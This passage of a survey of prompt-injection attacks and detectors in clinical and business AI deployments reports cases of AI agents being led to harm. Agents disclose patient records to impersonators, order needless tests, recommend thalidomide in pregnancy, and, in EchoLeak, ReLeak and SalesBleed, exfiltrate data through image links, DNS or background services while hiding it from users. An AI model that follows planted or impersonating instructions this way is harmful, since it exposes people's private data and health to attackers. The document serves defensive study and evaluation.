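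An operator needs access to the model's internals to use a probe. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can train one, but a hospital that rents a model over the internet depends on the vendor to do so. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs across many of its products.

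Kale and Vishwanath's experiments show how a probe can get a near-perfect score for the wrong reason. In the usual evaluation, researchers record agents under attack and label each moment by whether the agent has just read injected text. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable points and make the tool output longer, so Kale and Vishwanath tried a baseline that had no access to the model. It used only seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest output, and reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

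Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. Across six open models, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins at the default threshold. They also flagged 98% of look-alikes, which kept the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. Adding clean twins and look-alikes to the training data and using a different classifier reduced these figures to 17% and 11%.

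With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs, the improved probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the standard probe caught 79%. Most of that gain came from the new classifier. In applications that neither probe had met in training, the improved probe caught 82% and the standard probe 80%. This second comparison applies to a clinic that buys a probe trained on other companies' office software.

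Probes also differ in what they detect. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted five methods that use internal signals and ran them on 2,000 attacks against each of two open models. They scored successful and failed attacks separately against the same 1,000 harmless prompts. On a Qwen model, their version of PIShield detected failed attacks better (AUROC 0.90) than successful ones (0.64). Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, detected successful attacks better (0.95) than failed ones (0.69).

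A single AUROC for "attacks" does not distinguish between detecting every attempt, which a clinic needs when screening incoming mail, and detecting the successful ones, which it needs when working out which charts an attacker reached. Gupta and Tembey adapted all five methods to their own prompt layout, so the scores do not measure how well the original tools perform.

| Detector | Receives | Outputs | Time per check |
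|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | The text | A score and the rules that matched | Negligible |
| Trained classifier | The text, whole or in pieces | A probability | About 40 milliseconds for a small one (*Reflex-Guard*) |
| Judge: AgentWatcher | Excerpts, the user's task, the proposed action, rules | A verdict, reasons and the suspect instruction | 8.2 seconds |
| Judge: PromptSleuth | The system prompt and the incoming text | A verdict and a list of tasks | 1.8 or 13.6 seconds, depending on the model |
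| Known-answer test: DataSentinel | The text, after an instruction to repeat a secret | Secret present or missing | 0.7 or 1.6 seconds, depending on the model |
| Probe | The assistant's own activations | A probability | Very little beyond the assistant's normal work |

The times come from different hardware and text lengths, so only the large gaps mean much.

### The same detectors on unfamiliar data

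Akinrele and Gowda measured how well detectors' scores carry over to prompts from other sources. They trained detectors on 694 prompts from three public collections, then tested them on held-back prompts from the same collections and on three sets from elsewhere. They repeated the training with three different splits of the data and averaged the results. They also tested LLM Guard's classifier without retraining it.

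The table shows the share of attacks caught. For each set, the columns for the paper's own detectors show whichever one did best at a 1% false positive rate, so the rows describe three different detectors.

| Test set | Attacks / harmless items | Own best detector, 1% false positives | Same detector, 5% false positives | LLM Guard, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 109 / 40 | 74% | 94% | 27% |
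| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 384 / 384 | 46% | 59% | 21% |
| Injections and harmless look-alikes | 339 / 339 | 35% | 60% | 0.3% |
| Standard injection benchmark | 1,993 / 1,993 | 12% | 31% | 33% |

The 74% is weaker evidence than it appears. The familiar test set contains only 40 harmless items, so a single false alarm is a rate of 2.5%, and "1%" in practice means no false alarms. Much of the familiar data, and all the attacks behind the 46%, are harmful requests like those used in jailbreaking, whereas an injection aimed at a clinic can make an innocent-looking request, such as forwarding an appointment list. The benchmark behind the 12% is the closest of the four to that problem and has by far the most harmless items.

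LLM Guard did slightly better than Akinrele and Gowda's detectors on that benchmark, at both 1% and 5% false positives, but on the set with look-alikes it caught nothing at 1%. A commercial detector trained on far more than 694 prompts may beat their models, but its makers would still have to show that on data they didn't use to build it.

These low-rate figures are also optimistic because Akinrele and Gowda took them from the test results at the threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate. An operator has to set the threshold before the traffic arrives, and on unfamiliar text it may produce a quite different false positive rate. Attackers who adapt to a particular detector also do better against it than its published scores suggest.

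Akinrele and Gowda rank detectors separately by macro-F1, a score that balances errors on attacks and on harmless text. A simple word-frequency model scored highest on the look-alikes, ahead of every larger neural network. No model led on every set, so they argue that an organisation should choose a detector based on the traffic it expects and the rate of false alarms it can accept.

### How many alerts are real

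Suppose, purely as an assumption, that a company checks one million items a day and that ten of them are malicious. The web scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite found injections at about the same rate, though an inbox may attract more or fewer attacks than the open web. Give the detector the most favourable figures from Akinrele and Gowda's tests, 74% detection at 1% false positives:

- real alerts: 0.74 × 10 ≈ 7
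- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000
- share of alerts that are real: 7.4 ÷ 10,007 ≈ 0.07%

Fewer than one alert in a thousand is real, and three attacks go undetected. With 12% detection, the company would catch about one attack a day, and roughly one alert in 8,000 would be real. A clinic that handles 2,000 items a day, with attacks equally rare, would investigate 20 false alarms daily and find a real attack about once every ten weeks, even with 74% detection.

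The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 1% of items were malicious, as Kale and Vishwanath assume in their cost estimates, the same detector would produce about 7,400 real alerts and 9,900 false ones, so 43% of alerts would be real. They note that the 1% rate is close to one estimate for CVs and higher than estimates for web pages. The share of alerts that are real could therefore differ greatly between a recruiter and a hospital using the same detector.

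When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms matters far more than catching the last few attacks. Raising detection from 74% to 100% would add fewer than three real alerts a day, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 135,000 harmless items. A benchmark with 1,993 harmless items is too small to verify that rate.

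A common approach is to run a fast detector first and send only what it flags to a slower one, such as AgentWatcher. Running AgentWatcher on all of the one million items would keep about 95 GPUs busy around the clock, while running it on the 10,000 alerts would take one GPU about 23 hours. If the second detector wrongly flagged 1% of the false alarms, about 100 would remain alongside at most seven real alerts, which a security team could read in a morning. But that 1% rate would hold only if the two detectors made unrelated mistakes, and text that sounds like an order may well trigger both.

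The first filter's threshold also affects how much computing the second check needs. At the default setting, Kale and Vishwanath's standard probe would send 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the second check, and their improved probe would send 74,000. At one second per check, that would take about 88 hours of computing with the standard probe and 21 with the improved one.

For an organisation covered by HIPAA, having so many alerts is also a legal problem, because the 60-day notification period can start with an alert that a diligent team would have followed up. If one of the seven real alerts concerned an attack that later opened patient charts, an investigator could find it in the log among that day's 10,000 others. It is unclear how much diligence a regulator would expect from a team with that many alerts, though the organisation chose the detector and threshold that produced them.

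### Harmless text that looks like an attack

False alarms are more likely on harmless text that contains words common in attacks, such as "ignore", because a classifier can learn to react to the word and largely disregard the sentence around it. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found that ProtectAI's model labelled a programmer's question about ignoring a warning in code as an injection, and that most of the model's attention was on "ignore".

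Li and Liu built NotInject to measure how often detectors flag harmless text that contains words common in attacks. They compared how often words appear in attack collections and in ordinary prompts, and three people with security expertise helped choose the words most typical of attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each with one, two or three of those words, and Li and Liu checked them by hand. The four open-source classifiers they tested, including the ProtectAI model and the first PromptGuard, each wrongly flagged more than 40% of the sentences. LakeraGuard, a commercial detector, and Llama Guard 3, a general safety model, raised far fewer false alarms but caught fewer real attacks.

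Li and Liu also showed that training can reduce the effect. They fed a classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged. A single token cannot be an attack, so each flag exposed a bias. They then added harmless sentences containing those tokens to the training data. The resulting model, InjecGuard, had an average accuracy above 83% across attacks, ordinary text and NotInject.

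More recent models appear to do better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), several guard models wrongly flagged between 0% and 11% of the NotInject sentences. The worst of them was Granite, whose false alarm rate rose from 1.8% on sentences with one trigger word to 10.6% on those with three. However, most of these models screen for unsafe content in general, and a guard that is not very sensitive to injections will raise few false alarms about them.

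Clinical records are full of sentences with the features these detectors react to. A laboratory may write "disregard the previous potassium result", and a surgeon may tell the ward to stop a blood thinner and override the standard protocol. Some legitimate instructions also involve secrecy. A clinician may write that staff should not discuss a scan with the patient until the consultant has called, and a bank's compliance manual contains a rule against telling customers about a suspicious activity report. The wording of these instructions resembles an attacker's attempt to cancel instructions or hide an action from the user.

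NotInject does not test this directly, since its sentences are mostly everyday, technical and creative requests. The closest measurement is from Kale and Vishwanath, who replaced injections with harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Standard probes flagged a median of 90% of these at the default threshold, and the improved probes flagged 33%. The rate for clinical instructions could be higher or lower, because workshop reminders are milder than medical orders and AgentDojo's simulated offices contain no patient charts.

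A clinic can measure its own false-alarm rate by running a detector over a sample of old letters, results and discharge summaries and counting the flags. It can also use the sample to set the threshold, for example so that the detector flags 1% of normal documents. This requires no examples of attacks. Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds this way in applications that were new to their probes. The standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the improved one 74%, because the strict threshold already excluded most harmless text.

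The sample should include the documents most likely to cause false alarms, such as medication changes and corrected results. Otherwise, a detector could have an overall false-alarm rate of 1% and still stop half the urgent corrections from the laboratory. A delayed correction can harm a patient even when no attacker is involved.

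## Direct injection by the person typing

An attacker who types an injection as a user needs only access to the chat window, sees each reply immediately, and can try again with different wording. In a system that holds regulated data, the attacker usually tries to make the assistant open a record the attacker is not allowed to see or take an action it should refuse.

### One attempt at the clinic

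Suppose a patient wants her neighbour's address and next appointment.

1. She logs in to the clinic's chat window and writes that she works in the billing office, that her manager has approved the lookup, and that she needs the details for an audit.
2. The software adds her message to the context window, after a system prompt that limits patients to their own records.
3. The model generates a continuation. Its training favours both the developer's rules and helpful answers to users, and her claim makes the request look like an exception to the rule. Nothing in the model checks whether a manager approved anything.
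4. If the model outputs a lookup request, the software runs it with the assistant's account. If that account can read every chart, the database returns the neighbour's record.
5. The record enters the context window, and the model writes an answer that may or may not repeat it.

The clinic may have a reportable breach at step 4, whatever the answer contains.

Direct injection differs from the other routes because users have some legitimate authority to instruct the model. Vendors can train a model to ignore instructions in an email, but a model that ignored its users would be useless.

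Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, recorded a similar attempt against a simulated telephone company. The attacker posed as an internal billing specialist and said that another system had already verified the authorisation. The agent, running on GPT-5.2, returned the customer's name, email address, phone number and postal address. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) found in *Accessed, never disclosed* that false claims of approval also made medical agents open patient identifiers they did not need.

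Explicit rules in the system prompt can fail too. In a simulated hospital, Chen and colleagues told an agent not to order ten or more tests for any patient. A user then presented the session as a training exercise, and the agent ordered 34. A counter in the ordering software would have stopped it at nine. In *Permit* (2026), a small open model whose access rules were only in the prompt had a leakage rate of 14% when users told it to disregard the rules or posed as someone with higher privileges.

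### Outsiders and employees

An outsider who uses a clinic's public chatbot should see either no records or only their own. The clinic can enforce this by having the lookup tool take the patient's identity from the login, so the model cannot look up another patient.

Employees are harder to restrict, because a receptionist may need any patient's appointment time and a doctor may have to open the chart of someone she has never met. An injection can get an employee records she couldn't open in the chart system only if the assistant's account has more access than her own login. Otherwise, an employee who looks up a neighbour's records is misusing access she already had, which may still be a HIPAA breach because she did not act in good faith.

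A user can also request many records in one message. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a request for a list of every patient with HIV.

Attackers also try to obtain the assistant's hidden text. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) lists system prompts and tool descriptions among the targets in a medical imaging system, along with patient records, generated reports and the library of reference X-rays. A system prompt is not normally regulated data, but it can reveal which tools exist and which rule is blocking the attacker, information that helps them plan the next attempt.

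### The Korean study of medical advice

In a South Korean study, Lee, Jun and colleagues measured how far injected text in a user's message can change a model's medical advice. They ran 216 simulated conversations with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, and published the results as *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025).

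The 108 conversations with an attack came from twelve clinical scenarios, each run three times on each model, and another 108 conversations were controls. Software added the injected text to the patient's third message, and an attack succeeded if the model's next recommendation was unsafe. The models made unsafe recommendations in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 controls. The OpenAI model and the Google model failed in every attacked conversation, and Claude 3 Haiku failed in 30 of 36.

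The study used two types of attack. Context-aware injection used the patient's details to make a doubtful treatment, such as red ginseng for diabetes or oxycodone for a cough, seem reasonable. Evidence fabrication added invented meta-analyses or guideline excerpts to support much more dangerous advice, such as giving thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. Claude 3 Haiku refused the thalidomide request all three times, while the other two models accepted it every time.

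Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) reported that the bad advice persisted in over 80% of cases for all three models. The study it covered gives persistence rates of 69% overall and 39% for Claude 3 Haiku.

In October 2025 the team tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models, adding hidden instructions to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. The attack can therefore work on larger models, but fifteen runs of one scenario give only a rough idea of how often it does.

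All six models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models a clinic would buy today. The three small ones have training data ending between August 2023 and June 2024, and the larger ones between October 2024 and January 2025.

No patient typed the injected text, so the study also does not show patients attacking a chatbot. The larger-model test simulated malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, that changes the message on its way to the model. The text arrives with the user's authority, but an outsider wrote it and the patient is the victim. The models had no records or tools in these conversations, so the results concern harmful advice, not data disclosure.

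### Typed and planted attacks compared

Two medical benchmarks compare attacks in the user's message with attacks planted elsewhere. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) has 9,697 cases, including 644 direct attacks and 582 attacks placed in a retrieved document. The rest are harmless or borderline questions. A judge model rates the potential clinical harm of each answer from 0 to 4, with 3 or more counted as severe.

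Across thirteen undefended models, direct attacks caused severe harm in 64% to 99% of cases, and attacks in retrieved documents did so in 2% to 64%. In a smaller check in July 2026, the rates for GPT-5.5 were 63% for direct attacks and 0% for attacks in retrieved documents.

This gap is less certain than it looks because the test set had only 67 direct attacks and 64 in retrieved documents, and the two groups used different questions. The direct attacks concerned emergencies and medication, where a wrong answer is more likely to be dangerous, while those in documents mostly concerned research evidence and guidelines.

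The scoring matters even more. The benchmark counted an answer as harmful when the judge model's verdict was unreadable. For Meditron-7B, a medical model, the published rates imply that the judge gave a readable verdict on only 8 of the 67 direct attacks. It rated 7 of those answers severe, and the benchmark added the 59 unreadable ones to reach a harm rate of 98.5%. For Qwen-2.5-72B, most verdicts were readable, and among those the judge rated 34 of 57 answers to direct attacks severe, compared with 5 of 64 for attacks in retrieved documents. But two other judge models found no severe harm in Qwen's answers to the direct attacks.

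The medical part of DTap avoids this problem by checking what changed in the simulated hospital's systems after each attack. Chen and colleagues compared direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, with indirect ones planted in places such as tool descriptions or data the agent reads.

| Agent software and model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
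| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 60% | 38% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 71% | 47% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 62% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 52% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 49% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 30% | 19% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 43% | 48% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 66% |

Direct attacks did better against six of the eight agents. The researchers developed the attacks against an agent running GPT-5.1 and reused them unchanged, so an attacker who tailored them to a particular agent could do better on either route.

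Chen and colleagues found that results varied with the attacker's goal in a slightly different set of eight agents. Direct attacks got seven of them to order a needless expensive test in 72% to 93% of attempts. Attempts to make the agents collect or expose patient identifiers unnecessarily never worked against four of them and worked 13% to 23% of the time against three, but they worked 93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. A clinic therefore can't rely on the general finding that privacy violations are hard to induce, and has to test its own model.

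Plain requests, with no crafted wording, never made the eight agents violate privacy, but plain requests to prescribe a drug despite the patient's allergy worked about 47% of the time on average. The agents had apparently learned to protect identifiers much better than to check allergies.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest, outside medicine, in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models. Attempts to breach confidentiality succeeded in 7.8% of direct sessions and 29.8% of indirect ones. The medical benchmarks suggest that typed messages work better than indirect injection for changing clinical decisions, but they do not establish that the same is true for stealing records.

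### One checkpoint and a known account

Direct injection is the easiest of the four routes to monitor. All of the attacker's text passes through the chat window, so the clinic can place one detector there. The text comes from a logged-in account, so the clinic can slow down or suspend the account or question its owner. The clinic can also judge the conversation as a whole, which may look suspicious even if each message could pass alone. For example, a patient might ask what the assistant can look up, mention later that she works in billing, and then ask about her neighbour.

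Repeated failures also make an attacker easier to detect. The public contest recorded about 1.8 million attempts and just over 62,000 successes across both routes, or roughly one in 29. An ordinary attacker at the clinic might need fewer or more attempts, but a patient account that asks for other people's records a dozen times is easy to spot.

These advantages shrink in some settings. A public chatbot without a login ties the text only to a session and a network address. Reception staff who share one login can't be told apart in the log. If a malicious browser extension altered the message, as in the Korean team's simulation, the account identifies the victim rather than the attacker.

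### Detecting attempts to extract the system prompt

*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* tested three open-source detection tools under conditions that match direct injection. Gakh and Bahsi built a document assistant on GPT-3.5-turbo and wrote 11,000 prompts that made it reveal its system prompt, using five techniques alone or in combination. They ran these prompts and 1,000 harmless ones through LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff. LLM Guard uses a trained classifier, while the other two combine several checks, including comparison with stored examples of known attacks.

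| Tool | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff, with proposed repairs | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0% |
| Gakh and Bahsi's combination of Vigil and Rebuff checks | 98.1% | 1.6% |

At a clinic that receives 500 chat messages a day, LLM Guard would flag about 64 harmless ones and Rebuff about 17. Vigil flagged none of the 1,000 harmless prompts, which is encouraging, but that sample is too small to rule out a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.3%.

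The results support the claim that direct injection is easy to monitor, but only for a narrow kind of attack. All 11,000 prompts had the same goal and used known techniques, so they shared much of their wording. Gakh and Bahsi also chose some of the detection thresholds using the same prompts. LLM Guard's classifier did far worse on the other attack collections in Akinrele and Gowda's tests.

Vigil and Rebuff also look for leaks in the assistant's answers. They place a canary, a unique random string, in the system prompt and raise an alarm if it appears in a reply. In their default form these checks caught almost none of the attacks, although every attack prompt had made the assistant reveal its instructions. The model repeated the instructions but left out the string, possibly because it treated the string as a comment. Gakh and Bahsi then added a sentence to the system prompt telling the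 model when to include the string, and Rebuff's check caught between 41% and 94% of attacks, depending on the technique. This fix depends on the model following an instruction while under attack, and replies that disguise the leaked text can still get past the checks.

Gakh and Bahsi used prompt injection to make Rebuff's judge model rate malicious prompts as harmless, even after they replaced the original model with the stronger GPT-4o.

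Most of the attack prompts failed against newer models. About 2% worked on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A detector in front of such a model would mainly report failed attempts, which are still worth knowing about when they come from an identified account.

### Requests that differ only in their truth

Attackers can succeed without using wording that detectors recognise. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) tested airline and retail service agents that had to follow a company policy. Persuasion built around the policy, in which the attacker resembles a customer who knows the rules and claims to meet them, worked better than commands to override the instructions, emotional appeals or stubborn repetition.

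Suppose a doctor asks a clinic's AI assistant for the chart of someone who isn't her patient, writing that the person has just arrived in urgent care. The assistant should help quickly if this is true and refuse if she is just curious about a neighbour. Her message may be the same in both cases, and a detector that reads only the text would give it the same score. Whatever the threshold, the detector would flag both requests or neither, so it does no better than guessing on such requests.

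Checking the doctor's account doesn't help, because she is an authorised user. The rest of the conversation helps only if she contradicts herself. A better detector would not solve the problem either, because the missing fact is not in the text.

The clinic's other systems may record that fact. Before it runs the lookup, the software could check whether the patient is on the urgent care arrivals list. Similarly, when someone in billing says a manager agreed, it could look for a recorded approval. Some true claims leave no record, such as a doctor's statement that a colleague phoned for advice. For those, the clinic has to choose between refusing, which may delay a patient's care, and opening the chart on the doctor's word.

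## Indirect injection through email, web pages and form fields

A doctor can ask a clinic's assistant for a chart, but someone who emails the clinic has no authority over the assistant, so it never needs to obey instructions in the message, however reasonable they sound. This should make indirect injection easier to defend against than direct injection. However, the planted text takes effect while a staff member is using the assistant, with whatever access that person has.

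### From a planted email to a stolen record

An attack that ends in theft goes through five steps.

1. An outsider plants the text. They might email the shared inbox, fill in the new-patient form on the clinic's website, or post a comment on a web page that staff consult.
2. The assistant takes in the text during a normal task. Days later, a receptionist asks for a summary of unanswered mail, and the software adds the planted email to the context window along with the rest.
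3. The model follows the planted instruction as if it were part of the receptionist's request.
4. The assistant opens records, using the receptionist's permissions or a broader account of its own.
5. The data leaves through a channel the attacker can read.

Unlike a patient who attacks the assistant in the chat window, an outsider can't see its answer and needs another way to get the data out. If the assistant can send email, the attacker can try to make it mail out the records. If it can't, the attacker can try to make it put the data in the web address of a picture. Many chat windows load pictures automatically, which sends the full address, including any patient's name or diagnosis in it, to whoever runs the server.

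Researchers call an attack "zero-click" when it needs nothing from the victim beyond ordinary work.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, answers an employee's questions using the emails and files that the employee can open. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, built a working attack on Copilot and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct how it worked in *EchoLeak*.

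The attacker had no access to Copilot and only sent an email. When an employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot searched the employee's mail and files, retrieved the attacker's email among the results and followed its instructions. It put the most sensitive details it had retrieved into the address of an image in its answer. When the chat window loaded the image, it sent those details to the attacker's server. The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so an employee would have seen a normal answer, at most with a broken image.

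The attacker could reach anything the employee could open. For a hospital billing clerk, that could include insurance claims and referral letters, and for a loan officer, applicants' income documents.

Three built-in defences failed. Microsoft ran a classifier called XPIA (cross-prompt injection attempt) to catch injections, but the email's wording got past it. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise the kind of link the attack used. The chat window loaded pictures only from approved sites, but an approved Microsoft service requested the attacker's address for it.

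Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack on real victims. This is only mildly reassuring, because a victim would have noticed nothing to report.

### ReLeak

Researchers kept finding ways to steal data through Copilot. In June 2026, The Next Web described SearchLeak, a flaw that could expose emails, calendar entries and indexed files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs published three new zero-click attacks under the name ReLeak. The lab had found EchoLeak when it was part of Aim Security, which Cato Networks bought in September 2025.

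Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers used AI agents to write malicious prompts and test them on Copilot. All three attacks begin as EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot reads during a normal request, but they differ in how they get data out. They could reach the emails, documents and financial information that the employee had permission to open. Microsoft's XPIA protections stopped none of the attacks.

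| Flaw | How the data left | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-78501 | Copilot ran code that contacted an outside server from a supposedly isolated environment | 17 September 2026 |
| CVE-2026-124132 | Copilot created an office document or PDF containing a web address, which a Microsoft background service then visited | 11 November 2026 |
| CVE-2026-124115 | Copilot put a picture's address in its answer, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched it | 15 November 2026 |

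Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the background service could send the data after the chat had ended. A monitor that watched only the conversation would have missed any data sent then.

TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) quotes researchers who found that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement. Detectors trained on blunt commands may miss injections worded this way. A classifier that flagged routine business requirements would also flag much of a billing office's ordinary mail.

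The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the last fix came about three and a half months after the first report. Cato knew of no affected customers, and TechRadar reports no evidence of real-world use.

Cato's researchers argue that Copilot still cannot reliably distinguish outside content from instructions, and that each new feature gives attackers another way to extract data. Cato sells security products and benefits from such warnings, but the similarity between EchoLeak and ReLeak supports their argument. After two rounds of fixes, an organisation should assume that Copilot will still follow instructions in some emails, and should limit what each employee's Copilot can open.

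### SalesBleed

An attacker can also plant text through a public web form. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores a company's customer records, and its Agentforce product lets companies run AI agents on those records. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes SalesBleed, an attack that the security company Zenity published on 24 September 2026.

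Salesforce customers can put a form on their website where potential buyers enter their details, and Salesforce writes each entry straight into the CRM. Zenity's researchers hid instructions in such an entry. When an agent later processed the record as part of its normal work, it followed the instructions, looked up other customers' records and sent the results out. The attacker never logged in, and nobody had to click on anything.

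In its test, Zenity extracted company names and deal sizes, which data protection law mostly doesn't cover. But the agent's query tool could typically also reach account and contact records. A contact's name and phone number are personal data under the GDPR, and a non-bank lender's CRM may hold customer information covered by the FTC's Safeguards Rule.

The built-in Trusted URLs control was meant to stop data from leaving through links, but the researchers got around it using DNS, the system computers use to find websites. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August. Poireault mentions no customers who lost data. A year earlier, The Hacker News (2025) had covered another Salesforce flaw, ForcedLeak, which the head of Aim Labs described as a variant of EchoLeak.

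The Zenity researchers say the risk exists wherever an agent reads records that outsiders submit, displays links or images, and has tools that reach sensitive data. A clinic with an online new-patient form could easily meet all three conditions. The form can require a date in the date-of-birth field, but "reason for visit" has to accept free text, and a patient's account may run to several paragraphs.

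### How often models follow planted text

These cases show that such attacks can work against widely used products, but not how often they do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by planting instructions in emails, files and web pages that simulated agents would read. Of their 271,588 different attempts against 13 models, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

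The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. Some of the tool-using agents worked in simulated healthcare and finance. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a marketing email contains the planted text. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. Tool-using agents, the type closest to the clinic's assistant, were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%.

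In most scenarios, an attack counted only if a program confirmed that the agent took the harmful action and a language model judged that its final reply gave no sign of it. The published rates are therefore lower than the rates at which agents took harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply gave no sign of it in roughly half of those. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was about a quarter, so its published rate of 0.5% implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. The higher figures matter to a clinic because opening a chart without permission can be a breach whether or not the reply reveals it.

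On the other hand, contestants knew more than a real outsider would, because they could read the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks in which the agent takes a single turn.

A real attacker can make up for some of that disadvantage by practising. The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models, and the success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

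An outsider could subscribe to the same assistant the clinic uses, test wordings in private, and email the clinic only one that worked. The clinic might then see none of the repeated failures that can expose an attacker in the chat window.

All 13 models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better. The researchers also ran the 2,679 attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which followed 16% of them, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

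### What people have planted on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the web scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite, a search for injections that people had already put online. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They also used Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue internet-connected servers. Two reviewers, using software that grouped similar cases, confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches as injections.

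Phrases typical of attacks also appear on harmless pages, such as tutorials, software documentation and news articles about prompt injection. In Common Crawl, the reviewers confirmed 12,075 of 27,860 matches, or 43%. More than half of the pages flagged by a keyword rule built from this list would therefore have been false alarms, even though the researchers compiled the list from published work on real attacks.

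Most of the confirmed injections were not attempts to steal data. The table shows what their writers seemed to want. One injection can have several purposes, so the numbers add up to more than the total number of injections.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, for example by making it output nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal details or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
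| Make an automated visitor reveal that it is one | 3,096 |
| Override the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Extract hidden instructions or secrets | 13 |

Site operators wrote about four fifths of the injections found in Common Crawl, often to keep AI systems away from their content. If the clinic's assistant reads such a page, a detector is right to flag it, because the text could make the assistant depart from its task. But a security team that investigates the alert will find a website owner who objects to scraping, not someone trying to steal the clinic's records. Injections were rare in the web survey, and attempts at theft were a tiny fraction of them.

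Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. A keyword search misses unfamiliar or disguised wording, text in other languages and text inside images. Of the injections they found, 99% contained an explicit instruction to drop the model's task, partly because many of the search phrases were commands to do so. The EchoLeak and ReLeak emails were worded as ordinary business messages, so the search would probably have missed them. The survey also covers public pages, whereas an attacker who wants one clinic's records is more likely to write to the clinic.

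The researchers then tested whether models would follow the injections they had found. They chose 100 at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, presenting each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 tests. Models followed the planted instruction in 81 tests, or 1.6%. The highest rate for any group was 8%, for small models reading plain text.

Proprietary commercial models warned the user about the injection in 25% of tests, and small models did so in 5%. In six cases, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. A warning in the assistant's reply is a useful alert, but it doesn't show that the attack failed.

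The models had no tools or private records in these tests, so the results do not measure how often a web page could get an agent to open a chart. They do suggest that most injections now on the public web are crude.

### A medical report generator before and after a redesign

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, the software developer Liam Kearns tested planted text in an application much closer to the clinic's. The application writes medical reports from records of hospital visits, and for Covid-19 cases it also searches a library of reference X-rays for similar images. Kearns ran a total of 500 attack trials on the original design and a redesigned version, using five small commercial models. All the patient records were synthetic.

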